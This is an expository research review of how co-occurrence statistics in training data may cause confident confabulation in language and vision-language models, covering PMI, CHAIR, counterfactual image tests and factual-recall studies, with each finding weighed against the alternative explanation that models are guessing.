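# Co-occurrence statistics as a source of confident confabulation in trained models

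## What co-occurrence, confabulation and confidence mean

Language models are neural networks that learn, from large collections of text, to predict the next word. Related models learn to describe photographs or write code. All of these models sometimes state something false that would usually fit the context, and give no sign of doubt. A captioning model may list a fork beside a plate of food when the photograph shows none. A chatbot may wrongly say that an obscure person was born in a famous city, and a coding assistant may call a library function that has a plausible name but does not exist. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for output that is false or that the input does not support. *Confabulation* here means a specific false statement given with no sign of doubt, which is one kind of hallucination.

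There are two competing explanations for such errors. One is that the model learns which things tend to appear together in its training data, and this learning produces the error. The other is that the model lacks the fact and guesses because its training rewarded guessing, so these learned associations only determine which guess it makes. Telling the two explanations apart requires precise terms.

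### How a model learns what goes together

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe the procedure. The model receives a stretch of text up to some point and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The text itself supplies the right answer. The training program then computes a penalty, the *loss*:

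loss = −log P(actual next word | words so far)

The vertical bar means "given", and a probability written this way is called a *conditional probability*. The loss decreases as the probability the model gave the actual word increases. The program adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. It feeds in the actual word, even if the model predicted a different one, and moves on to the next position.

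The loss in this procedure depends only on which word came next, and nothing checks whether the sentence is true. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning anything in the context that narrows down the next word. If "surfboard" completes a certain kind of beach sentence one time in five, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "surfboard" a probability of one fifth there.

Learning from co-occurrence is usually useful. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn what sort of thing a dahlia is from a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers". It can learn that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* from a sentence about the book. It can also learn to connect professors with men from repeated exposure to sentences that begin "The professor said that he". Learning any of these lowers the loss, although the last is a *spurious correlation*,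 a regularity that predicts an answer without making it true. Surname and birthplace are related in the same way, since a surname is a fair clue to where someone was born but doesn't determine it.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined how much of a model's behaviour such regularities account for. They used more than 1,400 snapshots, taken at different stages of training, of models with 14 million to 12 billion adjustable weights. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the context. The third helps because coherent text tends to stay on its subject. These are correlations, and Michaelov and colleagues say there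 is still no direct evidence that similarity in meaning plays a causal role. Their largest model is also small by present standards.

Learning also goes beyond counting co-occurrences. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed models as they learned to connect words with matching tokens that stood for things in the surroundings. Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, used surface co-occurrence at first, but their later improvement no longer tracked the co-occurrence counts. This report therefore uses *co-occurrence* to mean that two items appear in the same sentence, document, image or program in the training data, and *association* to mean a model's tendency, learned from co-occurrence, to predict one item when given the other.

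### Measuring co-occurrence

The simplest measure of co-occurrence is a count of how often two terms appear together, which depends on how close they must be to qualify. Church and Hanks, two early users of such statistics in dictionary-making, looked for pairs within five words of each other. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted pairs within whole documents, because a finer count would have taken too much computation on an 800-gigabyte training set. Narrow windows pick up fixed phrases such as "bread and butter", while wide ones pick up terms that share a subject.

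In an invented collection of 10,000 documents, "beach" appears in 100, "surfboard" in 50, and both words in 20, so their co-occurrence count is 20. The conditional probability of "surfboard" given "beach" is 20/100, or 0.2, and that of "beach" given "surfboard" is 20/50, or 0.4.

A count of 20 means little until one knows how many joint appearances chance alone would produce. If the two words were independent, they would share 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5 documents. The actual figure is 40 times higher. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

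PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

The pointwise mutual information of "beach" and "surfboard" is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence. For comparison, *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) reports about 6.2 bits between "set" and "off" in 44 million words of news text.

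PMI adjusts the co-occurrence of two items for how common each one is. Suppose that "water" appears in 3,000 of the 10,000 documents and in 60 of the 100 that mention a beach. Its conditional probability given "beach" is 0.6, three times that of "surfboard". But we would expect "water" in 30 of the beach documents by chance, so the observed count is only twice the expected count and the PMI is 1 bit. "Water" appears in beach documents largely because it is common in the whole collection. Church and Hanks found the same effect in real text, where "a" preceded "doctors" 41 times and had a PMI of 0.95, while "honorary" preceded "doctor" only 12 times and had a PMI of 11.3.

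PMI can overstate the association between rare words. If two words each occur only once in the collection and happen to be in the same document, their PMI is 13.3 bits, far higher than that of "beach" and "surfboard". *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) lists this inflation as a general problem with PMI, and Church and Hanks ignored pairs that they had seen five times or fewer. Researchers who study obscure facts can't avoid the problem, because their counts are always small.

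PMI is also directly linked to the training loss. The formula can be rewritten as log₂ [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]. If each document is treated, for simplicity, as a single prediction, a model that assigns surfboards their overall probability of 0.005, regardless of the beach, incurs a loss of 7.6 bits when one appears. A model that has learned the conditional probability of 0.2 incurs 2.3 bits. The difference, 5.3 bits, is the PMI.

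### Three measures of confidence

A confabulation is worded without doubt, whether or not the model was measurably confident in its answer. Researchers measure that confidence in three ways.

One measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, which anyone with access to the model's outputs can compute. This measure can understate the model's confidence in a fact, because the model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

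Another measure of confidence is agreement across repeated samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. They then computed the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are across meanings. Entropy is zero if all ten answers share one meaning and one bit if they split evenly between two. Low entropy counts as high confidence, however much the phrasing varies.

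The remaining measure of confidence is the model's own stated rating. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked models for a best guess and a score from 0% to 100%. Models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers and gave scores near zero almost only when they declined to answer, so the rating adds little to what is already clear from the wording of the response.

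*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy across many answers. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of them are right. Such a model can still confabulate, because one in five of those answers is wrong, and if the model phrases them all as flat statements, the reader cannot tell which. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but adds that this calibration is in the models' internal probabilities and is not automatically conveyed to the user. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The two findings can both be true, since questions with fixed options are an easy case, and the second paper connects overconfidence with later training on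 human ratings, which tend to favour confident prose.

### Narrower uses of the word "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues use the word more strictly. They start, as above, from the idea that a hallucination is a wrong answer without any expression of uncertainty. Then they ask whether the model can be brought to answer correctly without extra information. They put each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several wordings of the instruction and five settings for how the model picks its words. A question that the model gets wrong in its original form receives one of three labels:

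- *Semantic illusion*: at least one of the variants brings out the correct answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no variant brings out the correct answer, and under at least one the model says that it does not know or is unsure.
- *Confabulation*: every variant brings out a wrong answer, and none brings out any doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues suggest that context can mislead a model in a similar way, so that it gives an answer that suits the prompt instead of a fact it can produce elsewhere. They attribute confabulation, in their sense, to information that the model lacks or cannot access. The confabulation label is provisional, because testing another paraphrase could still reclassify the error as a semantic illusion,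 but never the reverse.

In their counts, the mix of errors depended heavily on the instructions. When every instruction demanded an answer, 62% of the errors that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B made on trivia and factual questions were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. So once the models were allowed to admit ignorance, they mostly did so instead of making the errors that no rewording could correct. The large share of semantic illusions also calls for some caution, because the models answered the typical question in that group correctly on only 13% to 17% of its paraphrases, and with so many attempts some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses.

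Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in another sense, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers, so this usage is still current alongside the stricter one.

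| Behaviour, with no doubt expressed | Kim and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Wider sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time, learned from false data | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Different wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Each wrong answer is a confabulation |

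The wider sense applies from here on unless a narrower one is named. It covers any single statement that is specific, false and free of visible doubt, including both of the hallucination types that Kim and colleagues distinguish. It also covers a flat wrong answer to a question that they would class as expressed uncertainty because the model admitted ignorance when the question was worded differently. The definition is this broad because requiring the fact to be missing, or the answer to be unstable, would settle in advance part of what the two explanations dispute.

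### What would show that co-occurrence drives an error

Co-occurrence statistics are the source of a confabulation only if the false item is more strongly associated with the context than the true one, and changing that association changes the answer.

Kang and Choi's version of the first condition is a "biased" failure, in which the model's wrong answer shares more training documents with the subject than the right answer does. GPT-J 6B, an open language model from 2021, named Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 training documents and with its correct owner, Nokia, in 1,744. But a high count is weak evidence when the wrong answer is common throughout the training data. The same model gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19), and a model that favoured London for any birthplace would have made the same mistake.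 PMI is a useful check here because it discounts London's overall frequency.

Even a high PMI shows only that association and error go together. Testing the second condition requires an intervention. A simple one is to change the context. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which placing the word "airplane" before "I want to become a" made the language model BERT more likely to fill the following blank with "pilot". Changing the training data would be more informative. Kang and Choi illustrate their hypothesis with a hypothetical model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" 19 times. If the model still answered "Toronto" after being retrained without most of the Toronto documents, the association was not causing the error. If it now answered "Ottawa", the association had been overriding a fact that the model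 was able to learn. If it answered "Montreal", the association had determined only which wrong guess the model made.

The last two outcomes separate the two explanations. The association view, which Kang and Choi state as a hypothesis, is that heavy reliance on co-occurrence is one of the main causes of factual error. A strong pairing can then override a correct answer that the data contained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known statement of the guessing view, which is that models err where they cannot tell true statements from false ones, especially on facts that appear only once in the training data. They still answer because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

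The views differ on three questions. On cause, they disagree about whether weakening an association would restore the correct answer or only produce a different wrong one. They also imply different patterns of confidence. A strong pairing should produce the same wrong answer consistently and with high probability, whereas a guess among several candidates should show uncertainty in the probabilities or vary across repeated samples, even if the wording sounds certain. The third question is scale. Larger models store more rare facts and so should guess less often, but they learn from the same skewed data, and it is not obvious that size alone would weaken a strong association.

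## Image captions that name objects which are not there

The oldest evidence for the association view comes from image captioning, in which a model writes a sentence describing a photograph. Captioning is useful for testing this view because researchers can check the caption against the photograph. The model also has two sources of information, the image and the words it has already written, so researchers can ask which one led it to name an object that isn't there.

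### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied models that are now only of historical interest, but later researchers kept their measure. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, uses MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object and written captions of their own. An object in a generated caption counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the labels nor in the human captions. Both are necessary, because the labels omit many things that people call a "table", and people often leave visible objects out of their captions. The measure has two versions:

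CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

One model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", though the photograph showed no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was absent, so the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3, and it counts as one faulty caption under CHAIRs.

Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the model, named an object that was not in the image. Most of these objects would have suited the scene. The most common was a dining table, which often followed the words "sitting" or "top". An absent sink tended to follow the word "kitchen". One model's caption for an image of a man on a beach included a surfboard that was not there.

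If models add objects that usually go together, they should do worse when the usual pairings no longer hold. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested models on another group's split of MSCOCO, in which no pair of objects in the test captions appears together in the training captions. For TopDown, a model that focuses on different regions of the image as it writes, the share of faulty captions rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. Two other models got worse by 3 and 6 percentage points. These results are consistent with models relying on learned associations, although a model might also find it harder to recognise objects beside unfamiliar ones.

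Neural Baby Talk was the exception, improving from 7.4% to 6.2%. It builds its sentences around the output of a separate object detector, which had been able to train on images from the new test set. The other models had no such advantage, so the comparison was unfair.

Another result fits the guessing view better. Rohrbach and colleagues tested models with the usual next-word training alongside versions trained to maximise CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions. With CIDEr training, TopDown's score improved from 107.6 to 117.2, but its share of faulty captions rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Hallucination increased in three of the five models trained both ways. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises absent objects too lightly. Both kinds of training used the same photographs and captions, so a change in co-occurrence can't explain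 the increase. Training favours naming likely objects when a correct guess raises the score more than a wrong one lowers it.

### Tracing an error to the image or the words

To find out where an absent object came from, Rohrbach and colleagues built two simpler models. An image model received the same kind of visual features as the captioning models and estimated the probability that each kind of object was present. A language model learned from MSCOCO captions to predict each word from the words before it, without any image. For an object word w and an image I, they defined:

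image consistency = P(w | I)

language consistency = 1 / (rank of w among the language model's predictions)

Each score is an average over the objects in a caption. A word the language model ranks first scores 1, and one it ranks fourth scores 1/4.

In one example, a captioning model described a photograph as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the photograph had no fork in it. The image model's leading predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's leading predictions for the last word of the caption were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". The fork therefore came from the *language prior*, which is what a model predicts from words alone.

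Rohrbach and colleagues then removed parts of TopDown one at a time. Removing its attention mechanism raised the share of faulty captions from 10.8% to 14.2%. Removing information about where objects were in the image raised it to 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated least tended to make errors the image model would also have made, while the errors of those that hallucinated most resembled the language model's predictions. The researchers also followed one model through training and found that its errors matched the language model early on and the image model later.

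All these versions learned from the same captions, so they had the same opportunity to associate broccoli with forks, but they differed in how much they could extract from the photograph. Association seems to have determined which object a model added, and the quality of its vision seems to have determined how often it added one. The language score doesn't distinguish associated words from words that are common everywhere, as "table" may be, because that requires counting how often pairs of words occur together.

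### Linking errors to counted pairs

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, made such counts for a newer kind of system. A vision-language model joins a general language model to a *vision encoder*, a network that converts an image into numbers the language model can use. Their co-occurrence score develops an idea from Biten and colleagues, who had tried to reduce hallucination by altering the pairings in training data. For each hallucinated object a in a caption, and each other object b in the same caption, they add up:

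n(a, b) / [n(a) + n(b)]

Here n(a) is the number of descriptions that mention a, and n(a, b) is the number that mention both a and b. In the previous section's invented collection, "beach" and "surfboard" score 20/(100 + 50), or 0.13, while "beach" and "water" score 60/(100 + 3,000), or 0.02. Like PMI, the score discounts words that are common everywhere.

Captions with hallucinated objects had higher scores than captions without them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the formula adds up terms only for hallucinated objects. Taken literally, it gives an accurate caption a score of zero and gives higher scores to captions that mention more objects. Zhou and colleagues also found that models assigned lower probabilities to hallucinated objects than to real ones, and that hallucinated objects tended to come late in a description. The low probabilities fit poorly with the association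 view, on which a strong pairing should produce a confident error.

Qu and Xie (2025) ran a better-controlled study, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They tested CLIP, a pair of networks that learns to match images with captions and supplies the vision encoder for many vision-language models. Their versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, so Qu and Xie could calculate the PMI of every pair of words in the captions. They kept only the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times, which largely avoids the inflated PMI of rare words.

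They then generated 200,000 images, each containing an object for CLIP to identify and a second object. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97, and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. CLIP was worse at identifying a familiar object when it was shown with an object it rarely appears with. The gap isn't simply due to rare objects being hard to recognise, because PMI accounts for how common each object is.

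An image generator may itself draw unusual combinations badly, and it probably learned from similar captions. Qu and Xie partly avoided this problem by pasting a small picture of a second object into real photographs. The main object was unchanged, but accuracy was 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely appeared with it in the captions. Further training on such edited photographs, which changed the pairings the model learned from, cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but made little difference on the generated images.

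The pattern carried over to LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP. On open-ended questions about photographs, LLaVA was 15 points more accurate when the words in the question and answer had a high average PMI. Its errors on these questions were mostly failures to identify what was present, which is the opposite of naming an absent object. LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the things mentioned in a question frequently occurred together, which is more closely related to naming absent objects. This correlation was 0.77, but it was measured only on questions whose correct answer was "yes". Questions about whether a particular object is in an image, such as those in the POPE benchmark, can test whether the same tendency produces a false "yes".

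In *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that judge whether a video clip shows something abnormal. They searched the training data for objects that often appeared with phrases about normal or abnormal events. The models tended to follow these pairings and made mistakes when a familiar object appeared in a setting that changed its meaning. In a hypothetical case, a model trained on text that mentions knives mainly in descriptions of attacks might classify a clip of a cook as abnormal. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on pairs of clips that looked alike but differed in meaning, and performance improved on six benchmarks. This improvement is consistent with the models having relied on learned associations, but the training could also have improved their ability to detect finer details.

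### Familiar images with one detail changed

Recent studies alter one detail of something familiar so that the image contradicts what models have learned to associate with it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard, among other changes. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were ones that would normally have been right. On animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which reached 31% across all the tasks.

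The errors were also stable. Vo and colleagues asked two of the models each question five times, and the most frequent answer made up 93% of the responses on average. But Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinated objects in longer descriptions had low probabilities, so the confidence of these errors may depend on the task.

In one part of the test, Vo and colleagues used new grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models answered correctly about the odd cell only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers continued the surrounding pattern. Because the grids were new, pairings in the training data can't explain these errors. Some of the bias towards the expected answer therefore comes from regularities within the image itself.

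In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The test has 554 pairs of images, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears. The numbers are mostly small so that counting itself should be easy. Average accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. People, who saw each image for only a few seconds, scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number.

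The images from which Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part are the most relevant to captioning, because the usual answer then counts something that isn't there. Models gave the usual number for about 65% of these images, compared with 22% to 36% for images with added parts. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Recognising the parrot in the image was apparently enough to produce the usual number, whereas in the 2018 captions the missing object seemed to come from the preceding words.

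The main results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four of the open models raised their accuracy on altered images by only about 4 points.

### Weak vision as a rival explanation

The errors on altered images may instead come from poor vision, with association only supplying a guess. A model that can't make out a dog's fifth leg would sensibly answer "four", because nearly all dogs have four legs. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a model with poor counting ability would spread its errors over many numbers. But a model that sees poorly and guesses well would also keep giving the usual number, so the 77% figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

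*FineVAU* (2026), a benchmark for describing abnormal events in video, provides independent evidence of weak vision. The five vision-language models it tested could identify static scenes and objects but missed fine details and brief events, and often described abnormal clips as normal. Weak vision could partly explain the video errors that Zhang and colleagues attribute to co-occurrence.

Checking whether the missed detail reaches the model at all is one way to separate the explanations. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, and it could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. Accuracy was still 89% using the last layer of the language model, so most of the information survived to the end. Yet the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

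The classifier's result shows that the information was present, but the full model may not have been able to use it. The classifier was trained on more than 5,000 images made for this one distinction, and it could have learned to detect traces of the editing. The full model also had trouble counting when there was no familiar subject to bias its answer. It distinguished four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, so poor counting probably explains some of its errors on animals too.

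*When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, by Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), addresses the problem by questioning the model about what it sees. The model has to fill the blank in a caption. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model relying on the words may answer "volleyball". Fang and colleagues first asked whether soccer was being played, then who was playing which game, and finally whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer.

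Fang and colleagues compared cases where the image corrected a wrong answer based on the words alone with cases where the wrong answer persisted. In the persistent cases, the models did about 10 points worse at recognising the correct game and who was playing it, but 34 points worse at rejecting the false alternatives. Fang and colleagues conclude that attending more to the image isn't enough, because the misleading item may also be in the image. Part of the difficulty may come from the questions, though. The right answer was "yes" to the recognition questions and "no" to the rejection questions, and Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes".

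Sometimes a model answered all these questions correctly and still filled the blank with the wrong word. To see whether the language prior was responsible, Fang and colleagues measured its strength with this score:

P(answer from words alone) / [P(answer from words alone) + P(correct word)]

Both probabilities come from the model without the image, and a score near 1 means that the words strongly favour the model's own answer. When a model had passed every question about the image, its accuracy was 93% to 98% for scores below 0.99 and 90% to 96% for higher scores. Accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points, depending on the model, and some groups contained only a few dozen cases. Association can evidently override correct perception, but it seldom did so in this test.

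A more direct test is to weaken the association without changing the relevant part of the image. If the model then answers correctly, its vision was good enough. Fang and colleagues did this by rewording captions, for example changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". The meaning stayed the same and the models still answered the questions about the image correctly, but the weaker language prior could change the word they chose for the blank. Fang and colleagues selected these examples to show that the effect exists, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

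Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in their altered images except the parts to be counted. This adds no visual detail but makes the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points and the share of usual answers fell by 4.8, so recognising the subject had been causing some of the errors. The effect is small, though a sharp leg or feather can still reveal the animal.

Vo and colleagues saw larger changes when they weakened the association by removing the backgrounds from their images. The share of usual answers fell by 41 points, from 76% to 35%, but accuracy rose by only 21 points, from 17% to 38%, because other wrong answers became more common.

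The balance also varied between models. In another experiment, Vo and colleagues showed two models examples of a normal and a five-legged animal and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. With o4-mini, the share of usual answers fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, so association had mostly determined which wrong answer it gave. GPT-4.1's improvement looks more like the recovery of an ability that association had suppressed, although the model may have copied the number from the example, since most of the test animals had five legs.

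The opposite approach is to improve the model's view of the image without changing the learned association. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models crops and enlargements of the altered detail. With prompts that deliberately drew attention to the usual answer, GPT-5's accuracy had fallen from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones. The closer views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that limited vision caused some of their errors. Several open models did about the same or worse with the closer views, so seeing the evidence clearly wasn't enough for them.

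Rohrbach and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description. Fading attention to the image could explain this, but earlier words could also be prompting later ones. Rohrbach and colleagues saw signs of such prompting when they blocked absent objects from captions, since an invented cat sometimes led to an invented chair.

Attention also matters in the counting test. In the two models that Alzahrani and colleagues examined, the parts to be counted received 20% to 35% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. But association may itself cause low attention, if a model that has recognised a rabbit makes less use of its ears. Artificially increasing attention to the right region raised accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each. Blurring raised accuracy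 by about as much, and both gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between the models and people.

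## Factual recall and frequently paired names

A language model asked where someone was born has to answer from what it learned in training. Such facts mostly involve named people, places and companies, so researchers can search the training data for those names and count how often the subject of the question appears with a wrong answer and how often with the right one.

### Answering from counts alone

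Kang and Choi made this comparison in 2023 with models that are now well out of date. The largest model whose training data they could search was GPT-J. Their questions came from LAMA, a test that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. A template turns the fact into a sentence that stops before the object ("The capital of Canada is"), and an answer counts as correct only if the model ranks the right object first among the words that might follow. The test set had 8,856 facts across 41 relations, including place of birth, owner and official language.

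GPT-J and three smaller models called GPT-Neo had all learned from the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Kang and Choi counted the Pile documents that contained both a subject and a possible answer. They then built three baselines that answer the questions from these counts, without a language model:

- The *marginal* baseline picks the answer that is most common in the Pile, whatever the subject.
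- The *joint* baseline picks the answer that shares the most documents with the subject.
- The PMI baseline picks the answer that has the highest PMI with the subject.

None of the baselines uses the relation. Without a list of candidate answers, the joint baseline would give the same answer whether a question asked for a person's birthplace or their employer. Kang and Choi therefore also ran the test with such lists. In the strictest version, the candidates for a birthplace question were only the places that correctly answered some birthplace question in the dataset. With these lists, the joint baseline got about 60% of the facts right, matching GPT-J.

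A model could do well on this test just by following co-occurrence counts. The equal scores don't show that GPT-J did so, because the model and the baseline may have got different facts right. The baseline also relied on the candidate lists to supply the relation, which the counts leave out.

### Why counts predict right answers

GPT-J was more accurate when the right answer appeared in a larger share of the documents that mentioned the subject. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *LMEnt*, where they trained small models on Wikipedia and tested them on questions about entities of varying popularity. Their models answered 7.4% of all the questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model trained on far more text, scored 13.9% and 74%. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in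 Pretraining* (2025) followed the larger OLMo-7B, also an open model, through training and concluded that the frequency of a fact was the main influence on whether the model could recall it.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports a related result. When asked who wrote an academic paper, models made up authors more often if the paper had few citations. The study used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data, after checking them against Google results and counts of paper titles from Infini-gram, a tool for searching very large text collections.

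These results don't explain why a model gives a particular wrong answer. Documents that mention both Canada and Ottawa often state that Ottawa is the capital, so the joint count also roughly measures how often the model has read the fact. When the count is low, the model has had little chance to learn the fact, so the guessing view predicts the same fall in accuracy as the association view. To tell the two views apart, researchers also have to look at the wrong answers.

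One of Kang and Choi's experiments comes closer to separating the two views. They trained the models further on a set of 20,662 facts, going through it three times. Afterwards all but the smallest model could recall most of these facts, but they still did worse on those whose subject and object rarely appeared together in the Pile. The further training included the right answers, so the facts weren't simply missing from the data. A stronger pairing from the Pile may have overridden the new fact, or three passes may have been too few to learn a fact about an unfamiliar subject.

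In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tested which words models related to BERT rely on to restore a factual word hidden in a Wikipedia sentence. They hid some of the remaining words too and measured how far the right word fell in the model's ranking, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. For RoBERTa-large, hiding the nearest words lowered the score by 0.40 on average, hiding the words with the highest PMI lowered it by 0.22, and hiding the words that determine the answer (for a date of death, the person's name and "died") lowered it by only 0.14. This is good evidence that such models used co-occurrence as a clue, but the experiment measured how they recovered true words, so it can't show where false ones come from.

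In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took facts that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front of each question. The model completed "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota", but when "Microsoft?" came first, it answered "Microsoft". In the largest group of facts, the model lost 22% of its right answers when the added word was random, and 60% when it was a wrong answer the model had already ranked highly. A misleading context can therefore displace a fact that a model is able to recall. However, BERT may have copied a word it had just read rather than followed a pairing learned in training. Kassner and Schütze also point out that LAMA doesn't let a model decline to answer, so some failures on it may be forced guesses.

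### Wrong answers with higher counts

Kang and Choi list failures in which a frequent association may have overridden the correct one. GPT-J answered that Tim Mitchell was born in London instead of Detroit, that *La Promesse* was created in France (3,420 shared documents) instead of Belgium (87), and that Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo (43) instead of Kyoto (14).

In 38% of all GPT-J failures, the wrong answer had a higher co-occurrence count than the right one. Kang and Choi grouped the failures by the share of the subject's documents that also contained the right answer. The table gives the averages for each group.

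| Subject's documents that contain the right answer | Subject's documents that contain the wrong answer | Failures in which the wrong answer had the higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| All failures: 46% | 35% | 38% |

Kang and Choi conclude that co-occurrence bias is a greater problem for rare facts. The rise from 0% to 95% supports this less strongly than it appears to, because part of it follows from how they defined the groups. In the top row, every document that mentions the subject also contains the right answer, so no wrong answer could have a higher count. In the bottom row, the right answer appears in about one document in a hundred, so almost any common word would have a higher count. From the top row to the bottom, the right answer's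 share falls from 100% to 1%, while the wrong answer's falls only from 42% to 26%. Most of the trend therefore comes from the right answers becoming rarer.

A model that picked wrong answers at random would produce a similar trend. Suppose a question has 101 candidate answers, one of them right, and no two have the same co-occurrence count. A randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher count than the right answer 0% of the time if the right answer ranks first, 50% if it ranks 51st, and 95% if it ranks 96th.

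The overall figures also support the association view less than the examples suggest. In 62% of failures, the wrong answer's count was no higher than the right answer's. On average, the right answer appeared in 46% of the subject's documents and the wrong one in 35%. GPT-J often failed even when the right answer had a higher count than the one it gave. Some of these subjects may have been very obscure, since a person mentioned in a single document that gives their birthplace would belong in the top row. Failures on such subjects would fit the guessing view.

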